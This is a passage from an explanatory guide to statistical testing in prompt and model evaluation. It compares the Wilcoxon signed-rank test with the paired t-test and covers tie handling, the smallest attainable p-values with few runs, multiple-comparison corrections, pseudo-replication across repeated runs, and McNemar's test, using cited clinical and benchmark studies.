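A tie should count for something between a narrow win and a narrow loss. Dropping it gives a larger p-value than either would, so the evidence for B would be stronger if A had scored slightly higher in the tied pair. In 1959, the statistician John Pratt proposed including zeros in the ranking, where they take the lowest ranks, but leaving those ranks out of both sums. A University of Minnesota teaching page explains that zeros rank lowest because zero is smaller in absolute value than any other number.

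*On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compared the large-sample efficiency of Pratt's method and Wilcoxon's rule of dropping zero differences, and found that each does better in some situations. With a handful of runs the choice rarely matters, and researchers should just state which rule they used.

Computer rounding can also hide ties. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, gives an example with four pairs in which three differences should all be .05 in size. Subtraction on a computer makes them differ around the seventeenth decimal place, so the program ranks them separately, and a one-sided p-value of .50 becomes .56. Rounding the differences before the test prevents this. In May 2026, the R Project (2026) changed the default in the statistical language R so that differences that agree to seven significant digits count as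 tied. Moumni and colleagues treated two differences that agreed to 15 digits as distinct, but the new version of R would count them as tied.

### Exact and approximate p-values in software

Counting all the sign patterns is slow for large samples, so software often uses a normal approximation. With T as the smaller rank sum, it calculates

z = (T − n(n + 1)/4) / √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24)

and takes the p-value from the normal distribution. For five unanimous pairs, T is 0 and z is −7.5/3.71 = −2.02, which gives p = .043. The exact value is .0625, so the approximation can report a significant result that five pairs cannot produce. A continuity correction, which moves T half a unit toward its expected value, raises the approximate p-value to .059.

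The choice between the two methods depends on the program and its version:

| Program | Exact p-values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy, current | up to 50 pairs, or up to 13 if there are ties or zeros | dropped by default |
| SciPy, older versions | up to 25 pairs without ties | several options |
| R, current | below 50 pairs, with or without ties | kept, following Pratt |
| JMP | up to 20 pairs | adjusted, following Pratt |

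The R entry comes from the function's help page, the R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, and the last row comes from the documentation of JMP, a commercial statistics program. Older versions of R used the approximation whenever there were ties, even if the user had asked for an exact p-value, as Viechtbauer (2021) explained in *about a p-value < 2.2e-16* on R's mailing list.

These switches matter most for the small samples in prompt studies. Suppose B wins five of six runs and ties the sixth. An older version of SciPy would drop the tie, switch to the normal approximation without a continuity correction, and return p = .043. The current version returns p = .0625 for the same scores.

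Readers can often detect the approximation from the p-value. An exact two-sided p-value from n pairs without ties is always a multiple of 2/2ⁿ, so five pairs can give only .0625, .125, .1875 and so on. A published .043 from five runs must be approximate, since even an exact one-sided test on five pairs gives only multiples of .031.

The normal approximation is much less of a problem with many pairs. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of coding agents, averaged three runs per task and used the approximation to test the differences across tasks. Each task's score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so zero differences and ties were bound to be common.

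### What the test assumes and what it tests

The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are independent and come from a symmetric distribution, but it does not require that distribution to be normal.

*StatABench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models do statistical analysis, applied the signed-rank test to pairs that were probably not independent. It used Gemini 3 Pro to rate the work of two models on seven qualities, such as structure and use of the data, and averaged the ratings over three tasks. One model scored higher on all seven qualities, so the test gave p = .016, the smallest value possible with seven pairs. *StatABench* cites this result as evidence that its judge can tell the models apart. But all seven pairs of ratings come from the same three tasks, and a good solution probably earns higher ratings on most qualities. The data are closer to three independent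 pairs than to seven, and three pairs cannot give a p-value below .25.

Repeated runs usually meet the test's independence assumption, but as with the t-test, the p-value applies only to the patients in the test set. If B beats A in all ten runs because of a single note, the test still gives p = .002.

The test assumes symmetry because it treats all sign patterns as equally likely, which is true only if a difference of +.03 is as probable as one of −.03. The exact null hypothesis is therefore that the differences are symmetric about zero. As with the t-test, skewed scores are not a problem if A and B have the same score distribution.

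The signed-rank test is a test of the median difference only if the distribution of differences is symmetric, though many textbooks omit this condition. *The robusTest package* (2022) shows that the test does not in general have the correct Type I error rate for the hypothesis of a zero median. It offers a corrected version, but the correction relies on large samples and does not help with a comparison of five runs.

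When the differences are not symmetrically distributed, the test is best understood through averages of pairs of differences. W+ equals the number of positive averages among all possible pairs, including each difference paired with itself. The test therefore assesses whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is positive more than half the time. The matching estimate is the median of all the averages, called the pseudomedian, which is .044 for the 15 averages in the constructed example.

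R can calculate a confidence interval for the pseudomedian, but five runs are too few for a 95% interval. The widest possible interval extends from the smallest difference to the largest, here .027 to .056, and has only 93.75% coverage. If the user requests 95%, R prints a warning and reports an interval with lower coverage.

The pseudomedian can mislead when a prompt occasionally collapses. In the earlier example, prompts A and B have equal mean F1, but B narrowly beats A in 30 runs out of 31 and scores 0 in the other. The average of two randomly chosen differences (B minus A) is positive about 94% of the time. With fifty pairs of runs, the signed-rank test would almost always declare B better. The t-test would do so only if none of the fifty runs collapsed, which has a probability of about 19%.

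With five runs, the signed-rank test would never declare B better, but only because it cannot reject the null hypothesis at all.

### "Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test"

*Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts* (2026) compared the F1 scores of several models and stated that non-parametric analyses were required because the scores could not be assumed to be normally distributed, which is a common reason for choosing the signed-rank test. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that this reasoning is wrong and has done lasting damage in information retrieval, the study of search systems. Researchers in that field usually compare two systems on a set of search topics, often about 50, with one score per topic for each system.

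Urbano first argues that the t-test needs only the mean difference to be approximately normal, not the scores or the differences themselves. By the central limit theorem, this approximation improves as the number of pairs grows. Adding pairs does not make the signed-rank test's symmetry assumption any more accurate. If the differences are skewed, the test becomes more likely to reject as the number of pairs grows, even when the true mean difference is zero.

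Urbano traces the confusion to textbooks. Of the 25 he reviewed, 18 say that non-parametric methods don't make some kind of assumption, such as one about the distribution. Only two state that the t-test's normality assumption is about the mean, and roughly half don't mention the symmetry assumption.

Urbano measured skew in real data using 53,703 paired comparisons, formed from 1,209 sets of results from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. He then simulated 100,000 samples per condition with a true mean difference of zero. The table gives the share of samples in which each test wrongly found a difference. A skewness of 1 is about the 75th percentile of the TREC comparisons, and 3 is about the 99th.

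| Pairs | t-test, skewness 1 | Signed-rank, skewness 1 | t-test, skewness 3 | Signed-rank, skewness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0% | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 45.2% | 5.4% | 99.2% |

Both tests had false positive rates close to 5% with 50 or more pairs when the differences were symmetric but had heavy tails or took only a few values. Skew was the only departure from normality that made the signed-rank test fail.

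Other simulations have reached the opposite conclusion. Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2020), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, found that the signed-rank test had more power than the t-test and controlled Type I errors well. Parapar, Losada and Barreiro, in *Testing the Tests*, later recommended the signed-rank test as the field's standard.

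Urbano's explanation is that these simulations drew both systems' scores from the same model when the null hypothesis was true, which guarantees that the score differences are symmetric. Urbano, Corsi and Alan Hanjalic had already suggested in 2021 that skew might account for the disagreement. The two sides are therefore testing different null hypotheses. The signed-rank test is valid for testing whether two systems behave identically, but it can fail when testing whether they have the same average.

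The average score usually matters most when comparing prompts. A hospital that runs a prompt on thousands of notes has to deal with every error, including those from rare failures, so a test that underweights rare failures is a poor guide. Someone who wants to know which prompt does better in a typical run could reasonably prefer the signed-rank test. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, describes the test's robustness to outliers as an advantage. The tutorial also says that strict use would require testing for symmetry first, although it follows the common practice of skipping this step. With five or ten runs, a symmetry test would have very little power.

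Urbano's data also differ from run scores because a score on a single search topic can swing from 0 to 1, while an F1 score summarizes 200 patients. Differences between runs are therefore usually much closer to symmetric, except for prompts whose scores occasionally drop sharply or are close to 1. When the data are single answers from individual patients, scored right or wrong, the differences are always symmetric if their mean is zero. Each difference is then −1, 0 or 1, so a zero mean requires −1 and 1 to be equally common.

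With five pairs, however, the signed-rank test produced no false positives under skew, while the t-test's rate reached 13.6%. Urbano attributes the absence of false positives to the small number of possible rank sums, which leaves the signed-rank test unable to reject the null hypothesis. His case against the test is therefore convincing for large, skewed samples, but with five runs the concern is instead the smallest attainable p-value.

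Urbano prefers statistical models that include several sources of variation at once, and does not present the t-test as a universal solution. He also notes that nobody has yet analyzed permutation and bootstrap tests in the same way.

### Demšar's recommendation

Machine-learning papers often justify the signed-rank test by citing *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006). Demšar recommends the test for comparing two classifiers, but in studies that test both on many data sets. Each data set contributes one pair of scores, and the sample size is the number of data sets.

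As an example, Demšar compares a decision-tree program with one setting fixed at zero to a version with that setting tuned, using AUROC on 14 data sets. The tuned version wins on ten, loses on two and ties on two. Demšar splits the ranks of the ties evenly between the two sides, which gives rank sums of 93 and 12. With 14 pairs, the smaller sum must be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so the tuned version is significantly better.

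In this design, a researcher averages the repeated runs on each data set to get a reliable score and enters only that average in the test. The test then measures variation between data sets, which are independent of one another. Demšar distinguishes this from comparisons on a single data set, where the repeated samples are usually related and the researcher must take great care to avoid a biased estimate of the variance.

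One of Demšar's reasons for avoiding the t-test also applies mainly to comparisons across many data sets. A gain of .02 on one task may not be comparable to a gain of .02 on another, so averaging them may be meaningless, whereas ranking them needs only a rough sense of which gains are larger. Five differences in F1 on the same 200 patients are on the same scale, so they can be averaged. His other two reasons, outliers and the difficulty of checking normality in small samples, also apply to repeated runs. But he notes that the signed-rank test has less power than the t-test when the t-test's assumptions hold.

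Under Demšar's scheme, five runs of two prompts on one clinical data set therefore give one pair, not five. A researcher following his advice could test both prompts on notes from ten hospitals, average the five runs for each prompt at each hospital, and apply the test to the ten pairs of averages. The p-value would then be evidence about hospitals like those ten. Grushina and colleagues used this design with 24 data sets, averaging up to five runs on each.

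Demšar writes that the number of data sets can be as small as five, but a two-sided signed-rank test on five pairs cannot give a p-value below .05. His table for the sign test, which only counts wins, lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, although the exact two-sided p-value is .0625. The table's entries match a normal approximation.

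## When the two tests disagree

In the constructed example, the same five differences gave p = .0008 with the paired t-test and p = .0625 with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Disagreements with few runs usually arise because B wins every run by a similar margin, which makes t large, while the signed-rank p-value cannot fall below its minimum. With three to five runs, only the t-test can reach .05, because the smallest two-sided signed-rank p-value is .0625 for five pairs and larger for fewer. With six or more runs, either test can find a difference that the other misses.

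### One very large difference

Suppose B's F1 exceeds A's by .010, .012, .008, .011, .009 and .150 in six paired runs. The mean difference is .0333 and the standard deviation is .0572, so the standard error is .0572 / √6 = .0233 and t = 1.43. With five degrees of freedom, p is about .21. All six differences are positive, so W− is 0 and the signed-rank test gives p = 2/64 = .031.

The sixth run causes the disagreement. The table keeps the first five differences and changes only the last one.

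| Sixth difference | Mean difference | t | p, t-test | p, signed-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .013 | .0105 | 13.7 | .00004 | .031 |
| .048 | .0163 | 2.57 | .050 | .031 |
| .150 | .0333 | 1.43 | .21 | .031 |

The t-test gives weaker evidence for B as B's lead in the last run grows. The same thing happened in the earlier example where one of A's runs collapsed. The signed-rank test gives the last difference a rank of 6 in every row.

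A test that doesn't use ranks gives the same lower p-value, so the ranks don't explain it. A sign-flip permutation test keeps the sizes of the differences, assigns their signs in all 64 possible ways, and counts the patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Only the all-positive and all-negative patterns qualify, so p is again .031. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that includes this test and lists every sign pattern for up to 12 pairs. The test's smallest attainable p-value is the same as the signed-rank test's, so with five runs it cannot fall below .05 either.

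The t-test gives a different answer because it assumes the differences are normally distributed. Five of six values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of .057 would hardly ever fall within .004 of each other, so the p-value of .21 depends on an assumption that fits these data badly.

### What each p-value means here

The t-test's p-value of .21 is not evidence that the prompts perform equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from −.027 to .093, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with a very large one. One run supplies three quarters of B's total lead, and six runs are too few to estimate the mean difference precisely when it depends so heavily on one of them.

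The signed-rank test's p-value of .031 means that six wins out of six would be unusual if positive and negative differences were equally likely. It does not measure how far ahead B is. The pseudomedian of the six differences is .0105, a third of the mean and about what one fewer false positive adds to F1 in the constructed example. B may well beat A reliably, but by only one patient, a difference that would matter to few hospitals.

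A researcher with these numbers should look at the sixth run before choosing a test. In the constructed example, one more true positive adds about .023 to F1, so a gap of .150 corresponds to six or seven positive cases. Random sampling of words rarely produces a gap that large. If a program misread A's answers or the provider's service failed, the researcher should fix the fault, repeat that pair of runs and report having done so. If A does break down occasionally, B has a serious advantage, but one breakdown in six runs is compatible with a true breakdown rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

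With five runs, the lowest p-value a two-sided Wilcoxon test can give is .0625, so a paper that reports "no significant difference (Wilcoxon, n = 5, p = .0625)" may have found that one method won every run. The t-test's p-value of .0008 on the same data is stronger evidence if the differences are roughly normal, but five runs are too few to establish that.

### Simulations with a handful of pairs

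Some of the advice to switch to rank tests dates from the 1950s. De Winter quotes the psychologist Sidney Siegel, whose 1956 textbook had almost 40,000 citations by 2013. Siegel wrote in 1957 that with samples as small as six, "there is no alternative to using a nonparametric statistical test" unless the researcher knows the exact distribution. A researcher who follows this advice with five paired runs and a two-sided signed-rank test can never find a significant difference at the 0.05 level. De Winter also cites a 2009 simulation study of unpaired data by Janušonis, which recommended the t-test and advised against the rank test for groups of three or four.

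De Winter's simulations included a shortcut that replaces the scores of two unpaired groups with their ranks and then applies the ordinary t-test. With three observations per group, the shortcut produced false positives in 9.9% of samples. This happens because, if two prompts do not differ, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide six ranks between them, and in two of these every run of one prompt beats every run of the other. This outcome is significant under the shortcut, but an exact rank test gives it p = .10.

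The shortcut therefore appears to have more power than the t-test (62% against 46% for a gap of two standard deviations) only because it produces twice as many false positives. The normal approximation for the signed-rank test has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Six is the smallest number of pairs at which both tests can reach significance, and at that size the signed-rank test does so only when all six differences have the same sign. If the differences are normally distributed and their true mean is one standard deviation above zero, each has an 84% chance of being positive, so all six are positive about 35% of the time. The signed-rank test's power is therefore about 35%, compared with about 51% for the t-test. It detects about a third fewer real effects of this size.

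### Simulations with 20 to 100 pairs

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared the tests on data resembling language model evaluations. Each pair was one item, such as a question that two models both answered, and the main comparison covered 20 to 100 items. The comparison is therefore more relevant to tests across patients than to tests on five runs.

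The simulated scores were yes/no results, numbers between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. Their distributions included skewed scores, scores in two separate clusters, and scores that were 70% zeros. Arawjo simulated 300 data sets for each combination of settings, and measured Type I error with no true difference and power with true differences of .2 and .4 standard deviations.

| Type of score | Type I error, t-test | Type I error, signed-rank | Power, t-test | Power, signed-rank |
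|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 2.8% | 2.7% | 36.9% | 35.4% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

At these sizes, the choice of test hardly matters. The largest gap in power was on real benchmark results with scores between 0 and 1, where the t-test detected 72.9% of the differences and the signed-rank test detected 69.6%. For scores between 0 and 1, each test had a Type I error rate of 9.7% in its worst combination. Much of the excess over 5% is probably chance, because a 5% rate estimated from 300 data sets has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and 9.7% was the worst of several hundred results.

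Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for numerical scores because it is slightly more cautious in small samples, makes no parametric assumptions and is familiar in many fields. However, the test does assume that the differences are symmetric, which researchers almost always ignore, according to Urbano. The simulations could not show how much this assumption matters because the differences were symmetric whenever the true difference was zero. In the simulated data, the two conditions then had the same score distribution, which makes the differences symmetric. For the real benchmark data, Arawjo created the "no difference" condition by randomly swapping the two scores for each item, which also makes the differences symmetric.

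The earlier simulation study *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) tested hypotheses about the average and got a different result. Across more than 500 million p-values, the t-test and the permutation test kept their Type I error rates close to the target. The signed-rank test had high power but produced too many false positives, especially in large samples. If a comparison across hundreds of patients gives a significant signed-rank result but a non-significant t-test, skewed differences are a likely explanation, and a histogram of the differences will usually show the skew.

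Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Fifteen is a convenient cutoff, loosely based on the simulations, but Arawjo's results do not justify using either test on five F1 scores.

### Two comparisons on real results

Da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *GRAPHNETZ*, trained four designs of graph neural network, a type of model for data arranged as networks, with ten random seeds per design on each of three data sets. They used both tests to compare every pair of designs on each data set, making 18 comparisons. After correction for multiple comparisons, the same ten differences were significant under both tests.

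The two tests gave very different p-values. For the ten significant comparisons, the corrected t-test p-values ranged from .0000007 to .0005, while the corrected signed-rank p-value was always .0117. One design beat the other in all ten runs in each of these comparisons, which gives the lowest p-value possible for the signed-rank test with ten seeds and six comparisons per data set.

Da Costa and Modenesi point out that with five seeds, the lowest possible corrected p-value from the signed-rank test would be about .375, and the two tests would disagree. They still recommend the signed-rank test as the default for small samples, citing a 2016 paper about comparing algorithms over many data sets, the design Demšar had in mind. Their own calculation for five seeds is a good argument against applying this advice to five runs. They also suggest having more confidence in differences that both tests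 find. This is a reasonable check on outliers, but both tests use the same ten differences, so their agreement is not a replication.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, swapped the tests in a ranking of 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Each model had taken the exam with 100 variants of the prompt. They ran paired t-tests between models and used the results to calculate a rank interval for each model, the range of positions it could plausibly hold. They did this three times, with individual answers, prompt variants and subjects in turn as the data points.

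Replacing the t-test with the signed-rank test changed the rank intervals only when subjects were the data points. That analysis had the fewest pairs, and the differences varied most between pairs, since one model may be much better than another at law and no better at virology. Neuhof and Benjamini say that the signed-rank test suits differences that are not normal "or even symmetric", but without symmetry it does not test whether the mean or median difference is zero.

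The choice of data points affected the results much more than the choice of test. The models were clearly distinguishable when the data points were single answers or prompt variants, but many of their intervals overlapped when the data points were subjects. The smaller number of subjects does not explain this, because a random sample of 57 prompt variants gave much the same result as all 100. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only differences above 2 percentage points as meaningful, the intervals overlapped whichever data points they used.

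### Choosing the test after looking at the data

A common procedure is to apply the Shapiro-Wilk test of normality to the differences, then use the t-test if normality is not rejected and the signed-rank test if it is. This procedure has three problems.

With five runs, nearly every set of differences passes a normality test. The normality test also doesn't show whether the differences have heavy but symmetric tails, which the signed-rank test handles well, or skew, which the signed-rank test may handle worse than the t-test.

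Finally, the procedure tends to pick whichever test gives the lower p-value. The five differences in the constructed example pass the normality test, so the researcher uses the t-test and reports .0008 instead of .0625. The six differences with the outlier have a Shapiro-Wilk statistic of about .52, below the .79 needed to pass, so the researcher uses the signed-rank test and reports .031 instead of .21. This happens because an outlier that makes the differences fail the normality test also inflates the t-test's p-value.

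*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* describes this procedure but does not complete it. Each of its 60 normality tests used 48 differences, from six models that each summarized eight abstracts. When 28 of the 60 sets of differences failed, the researchers used the signed-rank test for all 60 and treated it as a test of whether the median difference is zero. That interpretation requires the differences to be symmetrically distributed, which the researchers did not check. The 48 differences are also not independent, because all six models summarized the same eight abstracts.

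In the same study, the researchers counted a result as significant only if the signed-rank test and a bootstrap confidence interval (calculated by repeatedly resampling the data) both supported it. Of the combinations that were significant by either method, 30% were significant only by the bootstrap. Requiring two methods to agree is a legitimate way to be strict, but with five runs, a rule that requires both the t-test and the signed-rank test can never find a significant difference.

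A researcher might instead run both tests and report the smaller p-value. With five runs, this is the same as always using the t-test at the 5% level, so the Type I error rate stays at 5% if the differences are normal. With six runs, the rate is between 5% and 8.1%, the sum of the two tests' separate rates. It is probably close to 5%, because when all six differences have the same sign, the t-test is usually significant too. Choosing between the two tests therefore adds fairly few false positives. The practice produces more of them when the researcher also chooses, after seeing the results, between binary and macro-F1, one-sided and two-sided tests, or several ways of matching the runs.

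*Evaluation metrics and statistical tests for machine learning* advises against the paired t-test for comparing models because outliers affect it strongly. That is a good reason when outliers are measurement errors, but not when they are real failures of a prompt.

It is better to choose the test in advance, based on the research question. *Normality and Sample Size Do Not Matter* supports this with a simulation of two independent groups of 10 to 500 observations. All four tests controlled Type I errors for every simulated distribution, and the choice of test mainly affected power. The t-test was the most powerful for normal and uniform data, and the Mann-Whitney test, a rank test for unpaired groups, was the most powerful for lognormal data. The study did not cover groups of five.

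Researchers comparing average scores from five runs or fewer are left with the t-test, and they should list the individual run scores so that readers can spot an outlier. With more runs, they can name one test as the main analysis and also report the other.

### Comparing several prompts

Most studies compare more than two prompts. Comparing every pair of four prompts takes six tests. At a significance level of 0.05 without a correction, the chance of at least one Type I error, called the family-wise error rate, is somewhat under 26%.

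The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. The Holm correction, which the Rett syndrome researchers used, multiplies the smallest p-value by 6, the next by 5, and so on down to 1, then raises any result lower than the one before it to match it. Both keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, and Holm never yields fewer significant differences than Bonferroni.

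Shaffer's procedure goes a step further by using logic. If A and B really differ, then A and C cannot be equal while B and C are also equal. With four prompts, once one pair differs, at most three of the other five pairs can be truly equal, so the multipliers are 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The raw p-values in this table are invented:

| Pair | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Shaffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
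| A and B | .0008 | .005 | .005 | .005 |
| A and D | .009 | .054 | .045 | .027 |
| B and C | .015 | .090 | .060 | .045 |
| C and D | .016 | .096 | .060 | .048 |
| A and C | .041 | .246 | .082 | .082 |
| B and D | .350 | 1 | .350 | .350 |

Five pairs are significant without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and four with Shaffer. Such large gaps between corrections are unusual. In Arawjo's simulations with scores between 0 and 1, tests distinguished the best condition from all the others in 39.3% of cases with Bonferroni, 40.5% with Holm and 41.6% with Shaffer.

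Four prompts make six pairs, so all three corrections multiply the smallest p-value by 6. With five runs, the signed-rank test's smallest possible corrected p-value is therefore .0625 × 6 = .375. It is .094 with seven runs and .047 with eight, so no pair can be significant at the .05 level with fewer than eight runs. With exactly eight, one prompt must beat the other in every run. A researcher who compares three new prompts only with the existing one has three comparisons and needs at least seven runs. Arawjo gives the example of a grid of eight models and five prompts, which makes 780 pairs and would require at least 15 runs for any pair to be significant after correction.

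The t-test has no such limit, but correcting for multiple comparisons also makes significance much harder to reach with it. With five runs, the strictest of six comparisons needs a t of about 4.85 instead of 2.78. Corrected thresholds also depend on the far tails of the normal distribution, and five differences give almost no information about whether the data follow that distribution there.

Correction for multiple comparisons is needed even with a large test set. Chandrahas reanalyzed the published MMLU accuracies of nine models, each based on 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, three were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 pairs. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, and each has a p-value of about .02 to .03 in an ordinary two-sample test without correction. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the answers to individual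 questions were not public. More of the gaps would probably have been significant with a paired test.

Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs, although only eight were of interest, because every comparison a researcher makes counts, including those left out of the paper. With prompts, informal comparisons count too. A researcher who reads the model's errors on the test patients, then rewords and retests the prompt five times, has compared six prompts, even if the paper describes only the first and the last.

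### Picking the best prompt on the test patients

Correction for multiple comparisons limits false claims that two prompts differ, but it does not adjust the winning prompt's score. That score is too high on average if the researcher chose the winner on the same patients, because the prompt with the highest score is likely to have been lucky with those patients and runs.

This bias can be estimated for prompts that have the same true accuracy. In the constructed example, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two prompts was .0130 for new patients and five runs, so the standard error for each prompt is .0130 / √2 = .0092. The highest of four independent normal values is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 is 1.77 above. The highest-scoring of four equally accurate prompts would therefore appear about .009 more accurate than it is, or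 about two patients out of 200, and the highest-scoring of 16 about .016, or about three patients. If those three patients were all positive cases, F1 would be about .07 too high, which is more than the difference between A and B.

Five new runs of the winning prompt on the same patients would remove only about an eighth of this bias, because most of it comes from the patients. A low p-value from those runs would show only that the prompt keeps doing well on the patients the researcher used to choose it.

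Neuhof and Benjamini discuss the same problem for rankings. An interval that covers each model's true rank 95% of the time can fail more often for a model that someone picks because it ranked first. They recommend simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of covering all the true ranks at once and so remain valid whichever model the reader picks. These intervals are wider, and they do not help if the researcher left the losing prompts out of the analysis.

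The most reliable solution is to choose the prompt on one set of patients and test it once on another, but this leaves few positive cases in each set when the condition is rare. Dividing the constructed example in half would leave 15 patients with the condition for choosing the prompt and 15 for testing it, and one missed case among 15 changes recall by .067. Choosing the prompt on notes from an earlier period or another clinic would save all 30 carefully labeled cases for the final comparison. Those notes can have rougher labels because they are used only to select a prompt.

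## Testing across patients instead of across runs

A nurse who measures one patient's blood pressure fifty times gets a very precise figure for that patient but learns nothing about the rest of the ward. Analyzing the fifty readings as if they came from fifty patients would make the nurse far too confident about the ward's average. Statisticians use the term pseudo-replication for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of the same units as if they were new units.

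Repeated runs of a prompt are repeated measurements of the same patients. In the constructed example, the unpaired t-test on ten F1 scores gave p = .005, which is good evidence that B would beat A again if both were rerun on the same 200 notes. Using that p-value to show that B works better for similar patients is pseudo-replication, because all ten runs used the same 30 positive cases.

Enough runs will also make any gap significant, however small. With the run-to-run variance assumed earlier, the standard error of the difference in accuracy on the same 200 patients is .01/√K for K runs of each prompt. To reach significance about half the time, a gap of one patient would need 17 runs per prompt, a gap of half a patient about 60, and a gap of a tenth of a patient about 1,500. A gap of a tenth of a patient could come from one borderline note that B classifies correctly 60% of the time and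 A 50%. Two differently worded prompts almost never have exactly the same accuracy on a fixed set of notes, so a researcher who does enough runs will nearly always find a difference. The standard error for new patients never falls below .0122, however many runs are used.

A patient-level test treats each patient as one data point, which combines that patient's results from all the runs. Extra runs make each data point more precise but do not increase the sample size.

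### The lung-disease study

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same answers and got p-values of .009 and above .99. The Stanford team wanted to turn clinic notes on interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, into data for a patient registry. They drew 100 patients at random from their clinic and took the latest note for each, and three specialists agreed on the correct answers.

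In a secondary analysis, two open-weight models from OpenAI each sorted the 100 patients into seven disease categories ten times. Both models received the same prompt, but the statistics would work the same way for two prompts given to one model. Across runs, the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had a mean macro-F1 of .923 (SD = .012), and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, had a mean of .901 (SD = .020). An unpaired t-test on the 20 run scores gave t = 2.93 and p = .009.

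Chen and colleagues then took each model's majority vote for each patient and applied McNemar's test, which counts only the patients whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Both models were right about 89 of the 100 patients, so they could differ on at most 11. The p-value was above .99.

The t-test had 20 data points, but the difference it detected could come from very few patients. Only four patients had sarcoidosis, and both models had a perfect F1 for that category. Missing one of the four would have lowered the category's F1 from 1 to .86 and macro-F1 across the seven categories by about .020, nearly the whole gap between the two models. Ten runs reliably show a gap on these 100 patients, but they cannot show whether it would appear in another 100.

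Majority voting also shrank the gap between the models, so pseudo-replication is only part of the explanation. The larger model classified 91.1 patients correctly in an average run and the smaller 88.0. The paper reports these accuracies, rounded to .91 and .88, beside the McNemar result, but they can't be the majority-vote scores, since the smaller model's votes were right about at least 89 patients. A p-value above .99 also means that one model's votes were right about at most one more patient than the other's. The smaller model's accuracy varied twice as much between runs (a standard deviation of .028 against .014), so many of its errors were probably on patients it classified correctly in most other runs, and a vote over ten answers corrects those errors. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the larger model is mainly more consistent.

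A hospital that queries the model once per patient would still see a gap of about three patients in 100. Neither p-value tests whether that gap would hold for new patients. The published standard deviations imply a run-to-run variance of about .10 for the difference in accuracy. By the variance formula, the gap of .031 would be significant across patients only if the between-patient variance were below about .015. Two patients on whom the models disagreed in all ten runs would push the between-patient variance above that limit.

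The study's main analysis has a related problem. Twelve models each answered ten yes/no questions about each of 100 patient notes, in ten runs. The published accuracy of gpt-oss-120b was 97.5%, with a 95% interval from 97.3% to 97.7%, which reflects only the variation between runs. If the 1,000 answers in a run were independent and 975 were right, the Wilson interval would run from 96.3% to 98.3%, which is five times as wide. Even that is too narrow if a confusing note makes a model get several of its ten questions wrong, because the answers are then not independent.

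### McNemar's test

For McNemar's test, a researcher needs one answer per patient from each prompt, and a majority vote over the runs provides it. Suppose the majority votes in the constructed example fall as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 172 | 4 |
| A wrong | 6 | 18 |

The 172 patients whom both prompts get right and the 18 whom both get wrong don't show which prompt is better, so the test uses only the ten discordant patients. Only B is correct on six of them, and only A is correct on the other four. If the prompts were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on any discordant patient. The chance of B being correct on six or more of the ten would then be 386/1,024, or .377, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives p = .75.

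This exact version of the test is cautious because ten discordant patients can split in only a few ways. A nine-to-one split gives p = .021 and the next split, eight-to-two, gives .109, so the Type I error rate is about 2%, well below the permitted 5%. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the example, it gives 2 × (176 + 105)/1,024 = .55. An eight-to-two split gives .065, which is still not significant. Mid-p values are less cautious than exact ones, but they do not guarantee a Type I error rate of at most 5%.

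For yes/no results, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, although the signed-rank test had slightly more power in his simulations on benchmark-like data. One reason is that his software prints a confidence interval beside each p-value, and the signed-rank test conflicted with that interval about three times as often as the mid-p test did.

McNemar's test also has a smallest attainable p-value, which depends on the number of discordant patients. To reach a two-sided p < 0.05, the exact test needs at least six discordant patients, all favoring the same prompt, and the mid-p test needs at least five. Two good prompts agree on most patients, so a study of 200 patients may have little more usable data than a study of ten.

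In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026) had several models read 546 descriptions of symptoms and choose one of five medical specialties for each. Gemini was right 90.3% of the time and Grok 88.3%, a difference of 11 patients. They used the exact test when fewer than 25 patients were discordant and a chi-square approximation otherwise, then applied the Holm correction to four comparisons. The corrected p-value for Gemini and Grok was .104. This is consistent with 17 patients whom only Gemini got right and six whom only Grok got right, which would give an uncorrected p-value of .035. If so, the other 523 patients had no effect on the test result.

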